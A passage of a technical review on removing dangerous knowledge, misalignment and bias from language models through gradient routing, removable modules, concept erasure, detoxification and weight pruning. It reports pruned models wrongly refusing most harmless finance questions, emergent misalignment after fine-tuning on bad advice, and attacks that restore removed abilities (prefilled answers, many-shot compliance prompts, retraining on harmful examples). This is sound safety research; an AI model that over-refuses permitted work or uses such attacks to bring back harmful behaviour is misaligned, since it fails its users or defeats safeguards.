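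It is also unclear why the method works. Documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to a harmless topic, such as baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, also cut misalignment, by an average of 9 points on the advice questions and 13 on the broader tests. More text about misconduct did not reliably help, since 1.8 billion tokens worked less well than 300 million. O'Brien, Young and colleagues suggest that with enough examples the model learns the misconduct but stops limiting it to the condition described, much as Gemini learned to show a trait everywhere. Settings tuned for the 120-billion-parameter model did not work consistently at 30 billion and gave mixed results at 550 billion.

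People who fine-tune a released base model have to know which of their data is bad and put the token in front of it, so someone who trains on flawed data without noticing would never use the token.

Geodesic Research has since concluded that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through a commercial developer's post-training. It has moved from full pretraining to midtraining, which lets it work with larger open-weight base models. It is now testing which kinds of earlier training best keep these models from learning misconduct during reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

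## Confining harmful knowledge to removable parts of the network

A quarantine token ties misconduct to something in the prompt, but the weights that produce it stay in the model. Other researchers try to control where the model stores what it learns. They let it train on dangerous text, steer the resulting changes into a small set of chosen weights, and delete those weights before release. The main attraction of this approach is that it may still work when developers miss some dangerous documents. If they could find every one, filtering them out would be simpler.

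### Gradient routing

Normally every training example adjusts every weight. After the network makes its prediction, training works backwards from the output to the input and calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the loss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes blocking parts of this backward pass, with different parts blocked for different kinds of text. The forward pass is unchanged, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction.

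Let v be a number inside the network and u any number computed directly from it. The gradient g(v) that training uses becomes

g(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where the developer chooses α for each kind of text. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 blocks a path. For language models, they turned this into a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Before training, add extra neurons to some layers.
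2. Train from scratch. On chosen tokens in the dangerous text, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, possibly below zero, so that mainly the extra neurons learn.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

Researchers tested routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it learned from the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When some of these stories were unlabelled, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did. It also made the model worse at the other stories, increasingly so as more text was routed. When all the forest stories were labelled, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on them.

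A test on a 0.7-billion-parameter model is less convincing. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then retrained it on two biology documents to try to recover the lost knowledge. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above on web text. The model had lost something specific to biology, but the gap was small, and retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

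### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes both what the method blocks and where. In every layer, it assigns one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons to the dangerous subject. Each text's label then determines how it affects the weights.

| Training text | Designated weights during prediction | Designated weights learn | Other weights learn |
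|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | On | Yes | No |
| Confidently labelled ordinary | Set to zero | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | Yes | Yes |

Setting the designated weights to zero on ordinary text trains the rest of the network to work without them, which matters because the developer sets them to zero permanently after training. Only some of the ordinary text needs this treatment. In the Wikipedia experiment, a random tenth of the articles outside the dangerous subject received it, and the rest were treated as unlabelled.

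#### One training step

A toy network shows how the rules work. It has one input x and two neurons, an ordinary one (O) and a designated one (D). Each neuron has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, so the output is

y = b_O a_O x + b_D a_D x.

Suppose x = 1 and the target output for a dangerous text is 4. With the starting weights below, the output y is 2. If the loss is ½(y − 4)², its gradient with respect to y is y − 4 = −2. The gradient for an outgoing weight is −2 times its neuron's activation, ax, and the gradient for an incoming weight is −2 times bx. The learning rate is 0.1.

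| | Before | Gradient | After ordinary training | After masking parameter gradients | After masking activation gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_O | 2 | −1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 |
| b_O | 0.5 | −4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| a_D | 1 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| b_D | 1 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Output | 2 | | 3.33 | 2.44 | 3.24 |
| Output with D deleted | 1 | | 1.89 | 1 | 1.8 |

When a network trains on harmful text, selective gradient masking calculates all the gradients as usual and then discards those for the ordinary weights, so the text changes only the removable weights. Deleting those weights afterwards removes what the network learned from the text.

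Cloud and colleagues' version masks activation gradients by stopping the backward pass at the ordinary neuron's activation. This protects a_O, which lies behind the block. But b_O lies between the neuron and the output, so training still updates it. After D is deleted, the output is still 1.8, because most of the dangerous knowledge has leaked into the part that stays.

Masking activation gradients also distorts what earlier layers learn. The full gradient at x is −2 × (1 + 1) = −4, with half coming through each neuron. With O blocked, only −2 reaches x, so designated weights in earlier layers train on a gradient that omits O's effect on the output.

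Starting again from the original weights, suppose the target output for an ordinary text is 1.5. D is off, so the output is 1 and the gradient at the output is −0.5. The update moves a_O to 2.025 and b_O to 0.6, which raises the output to about 1.22. D does not change, because weights set to zero contribute nothing to the output and receive no gradient.

#### Why missed text may end up in the same place

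Unlabelled dangerous text can update both neurons, as in ordinary training. However, if D has already learned the subject from labelled text, O has less left to learn. Suppose earlier training had raised D's contribution to the output from 1 to 2.8. The network would then produce 3.8, the gradient at the output would be −0.2 instead of −2, and b_O would move only a tenth as far.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In one demonstration with a 303-million-parameter model, they routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the activation vector. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

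Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish to be removed. With all masks off, Spanish text produced much larger updates to the designated weights than English text did. The other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, which fits the theory less well. Little Spanish ended up in these other weights, so the direction of the updates probably matters as well as their size.

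### Spanish stories and Wikipedia biology

In the language experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They defined leakage as the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount left unlabelled. When a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model's loss on Spanish after deletion matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7 per cent. A filter that misses the same text leaks 100 per cent by definition. Leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

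Isolating the Spanish also made the model worse at English. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, its English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80 per cent of the way through training. Spanish is also an easy subject to isolate, since almost every word is recognisably Spanish.

Biology on Wikipedia is a more realistic test, because articles about medicine or the environment can contain biology without being labelled as biology. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on 3.7 billion tokens and used Wikipedia's topic classifier to label articles. A weak filter removed only biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

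The table expresses losses in terms of training compute. A penalty of 95 per cent means that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 95 per cent less compute. The last column gives how many steps of retraining on biology it took to reach the unfiltered model's loss.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
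|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

Masking removed the most knowledge of biology and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The 5 per cent penalty on general knowledge understates how much worse masking did than filtering, because the filtered models did better than the unfiltered model. The computation saved on biology was used to train them on other articles.

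The removed knowledge is hard to restore by retraining. Each retraining step used 260,000 biology tokens, so 350 steps used about 92 million, roughly two-thirds of the biology in the original training data. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous text, recovered the knowledge in 50 steps.

Part of this resistance might have come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. To test this, the researchers retrained filtered models from earlier checkpoints whose general knowledge was as poor as the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long to retrain as the weakly filtered one, though its biology loss fell faster at first. Some of the biology was evidently easy to recover, but most was not.

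These models were too small for meaningful results on tests such as WMDP, so the evidence shows only how well they predict text, not whether they could help someone do something dangerous. Shilov and colleagues expect that a masked model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, as models trained on filtered data can.

### Modules for different users

In principle, one training run could produce two models, the complete one for vetted users and one without the designated weights for everyone else. In the Wikipedia experiment, however, the complete model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85 per cent, because so few of its weights had been free to learn the subject. Looser masking cut that penalty to 30 per cent, and the penalty after deleting the designated weights was still 88 per cent.

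*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, introduces a method for confining harmful knowledge to removable modules, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Each layer has a large core network and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. Text about virology, for example, passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core only with a set probability, which was one half in the main experiments. Ordinary text updates the core, and in a fifth of cases it also switches on and updates a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

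Letting virology text update the core helps the module learn the subject better, though it seems self-defeating. The researchers varied the probability of such updates in a model of children's stories and scored the result with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model did halfway through training. Raising the probability from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

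At a probability of 0.3, the results were close to those of filtering:

| Method | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning after pretraining) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Ratios for removed topics stay as high as about 0.8 because training on some children's stories helps a model predict others, so even a model trained on filtered data predicts unfamiliar topics fairly well.

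Roland and colleagues then trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, including after retraining on half a million tokens of a removed subject. That attack was far smaller than the one O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used against their biology filter, which involved 305 million tokens.

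GRAM requires fewer training runs than data filtering when a developer wants several versions of a model. Producing five versions, each with a different combination of subjects, takes five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM. The four modules allow sixteen combinations, and switching on all four did not weaken the model's knowledge of virology, although no training step had used more than one module. A developer who wants to release a single safe open-weight model needs only one filtered run, so GRAM doesn't reduce the number of runs in that case.

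A simpler alternative is to train a base model on filtered data and then teach each sensitive subject to a separate low-rank adapter. With complete labels, this matched GRAM with the same total compute, but it did worse when several adapters were active together.

The better reason to prefer GRAM for an open-weight release is that it copes better with bad labelling. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels in a 400-million-parameter experiment, GRAM removed the target subjects more thoroughly, with a compute ratio on those subjects of 0.60, against 0.85 for either filtering or adapters. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering. But they removed the labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents that look unlike its training examples, and a module may absorb those less well too. They list such errors as an open question.

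The results for larger models were encouraging. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, models with the modules deleted fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. The gap also widened for filtered models. However, the larger models still had more knowledge of those subjects after deletion than the smaller ones, and the two largest sizes were each trained only once.

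None of these experiments turned a GRAM model into an assistant. The researchers say instruction tuning or reinforcement learning could strengthen or erode the separation, and that it is unresolved how to instruction-tune such a model. One difficulty is that a single conversation may mix general and sensitive subjects, so it is unclear which weights should learn from it. Anthropic has not applied the method to any Claude model, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

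### Moving knowledge into removable experts

All these methods require pretraining from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move knowledge that a pretrained model already has. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and uses only the K with the highest scores:

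y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is an expert's output and gᵢ(x) its weight. The Qwen3.5 model in their experiments chooses 8 of 256 experts in each layer, in addition to one that is always on.

REX first finds the experts that the router uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. In each layer, it copies the eight with the largest difference and weakens the originals by scaling them down. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies. General text updates only the original experts, and the router cannot choose the copies for it. The router learns from both kinds of text, with extra loss terms that push it to send hazardous tokens to the copies and keep general tokens away from them. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and uses RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge in the rest of the model.

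The researchers also tested the effect of fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science portions removed. The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
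| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the new experts back in place, then deleting them | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deleting the experts before RMU lowered Qwen3.5's score by only 19 points, so most of the hazardous knowledge had not moved into them. Jin, Ma and colleagues emphasise a larger drop of 48 points, from 80.8 to 32.4, but by then RMU had already suppressed the knowledge in the rest of the model. The score of 32.4 is below the 46 per cent that always picking the longest answer would score, which suggests that RMU disrupted the model's guessing as well as its knowledge. General ability held up fairly well, with Qwen3.5's MMLU score falling from 82.4 to 77.2 and most of the loss in biology and health.

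In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, harmless fine-tuning undid everything RMU had added, but the effect of deletion survived. The score returned to within 0.3 points of its level after deletion alone. For Qwen3.5, the surviving effect amounts to about a third of the original model's lead over guessing. The same order held on a cybersecurity test, but the differences were smaller.

Restoring the experts during fine-tuning and deleting them again afterwards works better, because the experts can absorb what the model relearns. The developer must keep the experts and do the fine-tuning, so this method suits a company that releases a finished chat model. People who download the cleaned base model do not have the experts, so the relevant scores for models they build from it are 63.0, 64.6 and 55.7. The researchers did not test how well any version withstands deliberate retraining on hazardous text.

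## Editing a base model after pretraining

Most people who want to repair a base model did not train it and cannot afford to train it again. They can still edit its activations, train it a little further or delete some of its weights. These edits take far less computation than pretraining, and several greatly reduce harmful output. But the model has already learned the behaviour, so a drop in harmful output may only mean that the behaviour has become harder to bring out.

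### Subtracting a direction

The simplest edit is the projection described earlier, extended to several directions at once. If v₁ … v_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that carry a bias, the edited activation is

h′ = h − γ Σᵢ ⟨h, vᵢ⟩ vᵢ,

where ⟨h, vᵢ⟩ is the dot product and γ sets the strength of the edit.

For h = (2, 1), a single direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and γ = 1, the dot product of h and v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ and v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so h′ has no component along v. With γ = 0.5, the result is (1.4, 0.2), which keeps half of the original component along v.

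The harder part is finding the directions. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, proposed an algorithm called SentDebias:

1. List pairs of words that differ only in the attribute, such as "man" and "woman".
2. Collect real sentences that contain one word of a pair, and make a copy of each with the other word.
3. Run all the sentences through the model and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.
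4. Subtract those directions from the representation of every new sentence.

The method was tested on BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Six tests measured how strongly BERT's representations linked men and women to careers, mathematics and science, with zero meaning no link. The average size of the link fell from 0.354 to 0.256, but only to 0.298 when the method used simple templates such as "This is …" instead of real sentences. The method failed on some tests. In one, the link went from 0.108 to −0.437, a stronger association in the opposite direction.

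The edit also reduced the accuracy of a film review classifier built on BERT from 92.7 to 89.1 per cent, and lowered scores on two other tasks by about one or two points. One reason may be that SentDebias removes gender even where it belongs, as in "she gave birth to me". Liang and colleagues also had to re-estimate the directions after every fine-tuning, which is awkward for anyone repairing a base model for others to use. SentDebias did little to change bias in finished applications.

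### What erasure can guarantee

Other directions can carry some of the same information, so *Null It Out* (2020) proposes removing them one after another by iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the classifier's direction, and repeats both steps on what remains until linear classifiers no longer do better than chance.

Each round also removes something useful. *LEACE* (2023) describes a test on BERT in which 20 rounds meant to remove part-of-speech information removed 360 of 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still detect some of that information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on the difference between group means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds and disturbed other relationships between words less.

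*LEACE* explains why one well-chosen projection can suffice. It proves that linear classifiers do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same mean activation. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's mean. Because the usual training losses are convex, the group's average loss is at least the loss at that average score. So if all the groups share one mean, the classifier cannot beat giving every example the same score.

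The method, least-squares concept erasure, then makes the smallest edit that equalises the means:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Suppose only the first coordinate differs on average between men and women, but it correlates with the second. Plain projection would set the first coordinate to a constant, whereas this method replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second, which keeps the activations closer to their original values.

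The proof covers only whether gender can be read from the activations, so a job classifier can still treat men and women differently. When the researchers predicted people's jobs from BERT's representations of short biographies, erasing gender cut the typical gap between men and women in correct predictions from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. When they refitted the job classifier on the edited representations, however, the gap rose to 0.158, so about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared.

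A likely reason is that equal means overall do not imply equal means within each job. If nurses and surgeons have different representations, and more of the women are nurses, then equalising the overall means creates a gender difference within at least one of the jobs, which a refitted classifier can use. Fine-tuning a base model also fits a new classifier to its representations, so this is a serious weakness in a fix applied before fine-tuning.

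The guarantee also covers only average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that ranking people by a linear score can still separate two groups better than chance when the group means are equal. If three people in one group score −1, −1 and 2, and everyone in the other group scores 0, both averages are 0. But a member of the second group outranks a member of the first in two-thirds of the pairs, an AUC of 0.67.

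A non-linear classifier may do much better than a linear one. Suppose one group's activations lie at −1 and +1 along some line, and the other group's all lie at 0. The means are equal, but the rule "more than 0.5 from zero" separates the groups perfectly. The later layers of a language model are also non-linear, so the model may be able to recover a concept that no linear probe can find.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that, in practice, non-linear probes readily recover attributes after erasure, and proposes an eraser with guarantees against such probes under stated conditions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) also defends against non-linear probes, and measures how much the defence reduces usefulness. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became steadily harder to recover as the edit kept fewer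 dimensions. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can block every non-linear probe without destroying useful information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

An edit usually has to act at many layers to change what a base model writes. Concept scrubbing applies least-squares erasure at the first layer, passes the edited activations on, fits a new eraser at the second layer, and so on. On LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The model therefore depended on the erased information. But grammar is a far broader concept than a stereotype about nurses, for example, and the experiment did not measure harm.

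### Training on reversed stereotypes

Further training changes the model's weights instead of intercepting its activations. In counterfactual data augmentation, a developer adds copies of sentences with the group words swapped, so that "he is a surgeon" also appears as "she is a surgeon", and trains the model on the result. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their own method, BiasUnlearn, with a version of counterfactual data augmentation that trained on StereoSet sentences that contradict a stereotype.

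BiasUnlearn trains a low-rank adapter with three losses:

L = α₁L_forget + α₂L_retain + α₃L_KL.

The forgetting loss makes stereotyped sentences less probable than they were in the original model, and its effect weakens as their probability falls. The retention loss is the ordinary training loss on sentences that contradict the stereotype. The last loss keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones. To avoid creating the opposite bias, Liu and colleagues swap the sentences to forget with the sentences to retain whenever the score for a type of bias drops below 50.

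The table shows how often two base models preferred the stereotyped sentence in a pair, with 50 per cent as the target. The language score measures how often a model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

| Model and method | StereoSet | Change in language score | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | CrowS-Pairs, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 65.2 | | 63.0 | 54.7 | 69.5 |
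| Counterfactual data | 47.6 | +1.7 | 58.8 | 54.1 | 71.4 |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.9 | −1.4 | 51.2 | 47.2 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 67.7 | | 60.3 | 59.1 | 74.3 |
| Counterfactual data | 55.2 | +4.3 | 40.1 | 55.4 | 51.4 |
| BiasUnlearn | 51.7 | −0.4 | 49.6 | 50.3 | 52.4 |

CrowS-Pairs is the fairer test, because both methods trained on sentences from StereoSet. On CrowS-Pairs, counterfactual data barely helped Mistral and reversed Llama's gender bias. BiasUnlearn scored close to 50 throughout and lowered the language score only slightly. However, a model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half the pairs and strongly rejects it in the other half would also score 50. BiasUnlearn uses the same kind of score to guide its training, so its results may make the model look less biased than it is.

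Liu and colleagues also added the adapters they had trained on the base models to the developers' instruction-tuned versions. The StereoSet score fell from 65.2 to 53.6 for Mistral and from 66.0 to 50.8 for Llama. They conclude that biases become fixed in pretraining, and that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be essentially unbiased too. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second does not follow, because they added the adapters after instruction tuning and so did not test whether the correction would last through it. It is also unclear whether the adapters erased the biased associations or only outweighed them, since the original weights are still there.

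### Moving away from toxic text

Another way to detoxify a model begins by making a copy of it worse. A developer fine-tunes the copy on toxic text, records how each weight changed, and moves the original weights the other way:

τ = θ_toxic − θ_base

θ_new = θ_base − λτ.

If training a copy of the model on toxic text moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, subtracting half of that change (λ = 0.5) from the original weight gives 0.46. The method assumes that the opposite of a harmful change is helpful, which may be true for a small step but not for a large one. The copy also learns other things from the toxic text, such as an informal style, and subtraction reverses those too.

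The right editing strength varies widely between models. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) found in *UNIDETOX* that λ = 0.14 gave OPT-6.7B's output a perplexity of 26, but raised LLaMA2-7B's to 73 and Falcon-7B's to 276. The method also requires a separate toxic copy of every model.

Their own method, UniDetox, turns the correction into text that any model can train on. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech, and then generated text that the original GPT-2 found more probable than the toxic copy did. The score for a text x is

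s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x).

They allowed only tokens that the original model considered reasonably likely, because text chosen by this score alone is often incoherent. For a small τ, the score is approximately

s(x) ≈ −τ · ∇log p_base(x).

Training on x moves the weights along this gradient, so training on high-scoring text moves them away from toxicity, much as subtraction does. This derivation applies only to GPT-2, and experiments are needed to find out whether the same text works on other models.

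The table shows toxicity probability over 25 continuations and accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 per cent. The Detoxify classifier scored toxicity on prompts about social groups. The UniDetox figures are for the higher of two learning rates.

| Base model | Toxicity: original | Weight subtraction | UniDetox | MMLU: original | Weight subtraction | UniDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 34.4 | 30.7 | 30.2 |
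| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 39.3 | 29.9 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 36.3 |

UniDetox reduced toxicity much more than subtraction did. It also reduced toxicity on prompts about disabled people, a group the hate-speech examples had not covered. With the lower learning rate, though, LLaMA2's toxicity fell only to 0.55.

The damage is larger than it looks, because LLaMA2 lost about a third of its lead over random guessing on MMLU and OPT lost nearly half. Their output also became more repetitive. In LLaMA2's continuations, the ratio of distinct word pairs to length fell from 0.42 to 0.24. Part of the drop in toxicity may come from blander writing. Lu and colleagues also trained models on ordinary GPT-2 text, chosen without comparing it to the toxic copy. Falcon's toxicity fell to 0.46, a drop about half as large as with UniDetox, but LLaMA2's hardly changed.

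All these scores measure what the models write when prompted. They do not show whether the models have lost the ability to write abuse, or whether a little training on toxic text would bring it back.

### Scrambling activations on dangerous text

Circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, aims at knowledge instead of bias or tone. If h is the original activation and h′ the new one, a common way to write its two objectives is

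benign text: minimise ‖h′ − h‖²

harmful text: minimise max(0, cos(h′, h)).

For h = (2, 1), the vector (−1, 2) meets the second objective because its dot product with h is −2 + 2 = 0. The projected vector from earlier, (0.8, −0.6), does not, because its dot product with h is 1. Projection removes only one component of the activation, while circuit breaking is meant to disrupt the whole activation so that later layers can no longer use it.

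Latent adversarial training adds an opponent. At each training step, an optimiser looks for a disturbance δ to the activations that makes the model produce the unwanted output, and training then adjusts the weights θ to resist it:

min over θ of max over δ of L(h + δ; θ).

The loss L is high when the model misbehaves. The training targets abilities that ordinary prompts would leave hidden. O'Brien and colleagues found each disturbance in four optimisation steps and applied disturbances at six layers, the same ones that had the circuit-breaking adapters.

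The models had no formal instruction tuning. Circuit breaking reduced their general ability only slightly, about as much as filtering did. It lowered scores on the multiple-choice biology questions slightly more than filtering, and on the fill-in-the-blank version slightly less. It held up better than filtering when prompts contained 16 solved examples. Adding latent adversarial training changed little overall, though it helped against some prompt-based attacks.

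The earlier comparison with filtering showed that circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge, and that harmless fine-tuning soon undoes the suppression. One possible reason is that a model could meet the circuit-breaking objective without losing any information. Rotating every harmful activation by the same 90 degrees would make each one perpendicular to the original but preserve its content, so later training would only have to learn the new orientation.

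### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, set individual weights to zero. They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model and gave every weight W the score

I = W · ∂L/∂W,

where L is the loss on the harmful answer. Setting W to zero changes L by about −I. A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of −0.5 scores −0.2, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.2 and makes the harmful answer less probable. The researchers chose the weights with the most negative scores, but spared any that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

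This left 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Deleting them sharply reduced harmful answers from three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5). The reduction persisted when an attacker supplied the first words of the answer and when the researchers disabled refusal. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

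Different kinds of harm shared some of these weights. Deleting the weights identified using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Before each such test, the researchers removed any training example that belonged to both categories, so overlapping examples do not explain the result.

Base models responded less consistently. For attacks in which the attacker wrote the opening words, the table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved while the TriviaQA score fell by at most five percentage points.

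| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 92.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3% | 65.5% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 70.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4% | 94.0% |

For OLMo-3, the figure rose from 37.1 per cent after pretraining to 46.4 per cent after midtraining and 70.4 per cent after training on long documents, the last stage of training the base model. After preference training it was 98 per cent. The Qwen base models look like exceptions, probably because their training data included examples of refusal. They already refused 40 to 48 per cent of the requests before pruning. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a few weights that a developer can remove separately. If so, pruning is poorly suited to a base model that has had no such training.

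Pruning also makes models too cautious. The pruned Llama chat model refused 70 per cent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2 per cent. Scores on most standard ability tests changed little, and the largest drop was in following instructions. Some attacks still worked. After a prompt containing 256 invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the pruned Llama scored 0.24 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.43 before pruning.

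The pruned models kept their knowledge of harmful subjects. They could still recognise a harmful request and explain the danger, and fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer such requests, though some of the restored answers had the right format but no usable detail. Fine-tuning on harmless examples undid less of the edit and left the pruned models safer than unpruned ones.

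The same technique can make a model less likely to develop emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to misconduct on other subjects. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, found the weights that supported the bad advice, and deleted those weights from the original models. When they repeated the fine-tuning, the pruned models still learned to give the bad advice but were less often malicious on other subjects. Deleting the weights used to comply with harmful requests helped only occasionally, so such compliance and emergent misalignment seem to depend on largely different weights.

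## Whether bias fixes carry over to fine-tuned and prompted models

Liu and colleagues expected models fine-tuned from an unbiased base to be essentially unbiased too, but did not test this. Other researchers have tested it, mostly on older models, by comparing measurements of intrinsic and extrinsic bias. Intrinsic bias appears in a model's activations or word probabilities, as when the word "nurse" makes "she" more likely. Extrinsic bias is unequal treatment in an application, as when a recruitment classifier fails to identify qualified women. A bias fix carries over if lowering intrinsic bias also lowers extrinsic bias.

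### What the bias transfer hypothesis predicts

Steed and colleagues use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that stereotypes learned in pretraining pass through fine-tuning and cause harm in the finished application. In its strong form, the hypothesis implies that weakening the base model's stereotypes about a group should reduce the application's bias toward that group. In a weaker form, the fine-tuning data may also contribute to the harm, but the base model's bias should explain more of it than the data does.

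Even the weaker form is demanding, because a base model could contribute a little to an application's bias without being the main cause. Fixing the base model would then help somewhat, but would not be enough on its own.

### Reducing bias in an earlier fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues got the more encouraging result, with a fix made during an intermediate fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on one task, using a method that reduces bias.
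2. Discard the output layer and attach a new one.
3. Fine-tune the whole model on new data, with no further attempt to reduce bias.

For hate speech, the method in step 1 was to penalise reliance on the names of groups:

L = L_task + α Σ φ(w, x)².

Here φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction when the word w is deleted from the text x, the sum runs over group names in the text, and α sets the size of the penalty. If deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" lowered the hate score from 0.7 to 0.2, φ would be 0.5 and the penalty would be 0.25α. For dialect and gender, they mostly used an adversary instead, which is a second classifier trained to predict the dialect or gender from the model's activations while the model is trained to make those predictions fail.

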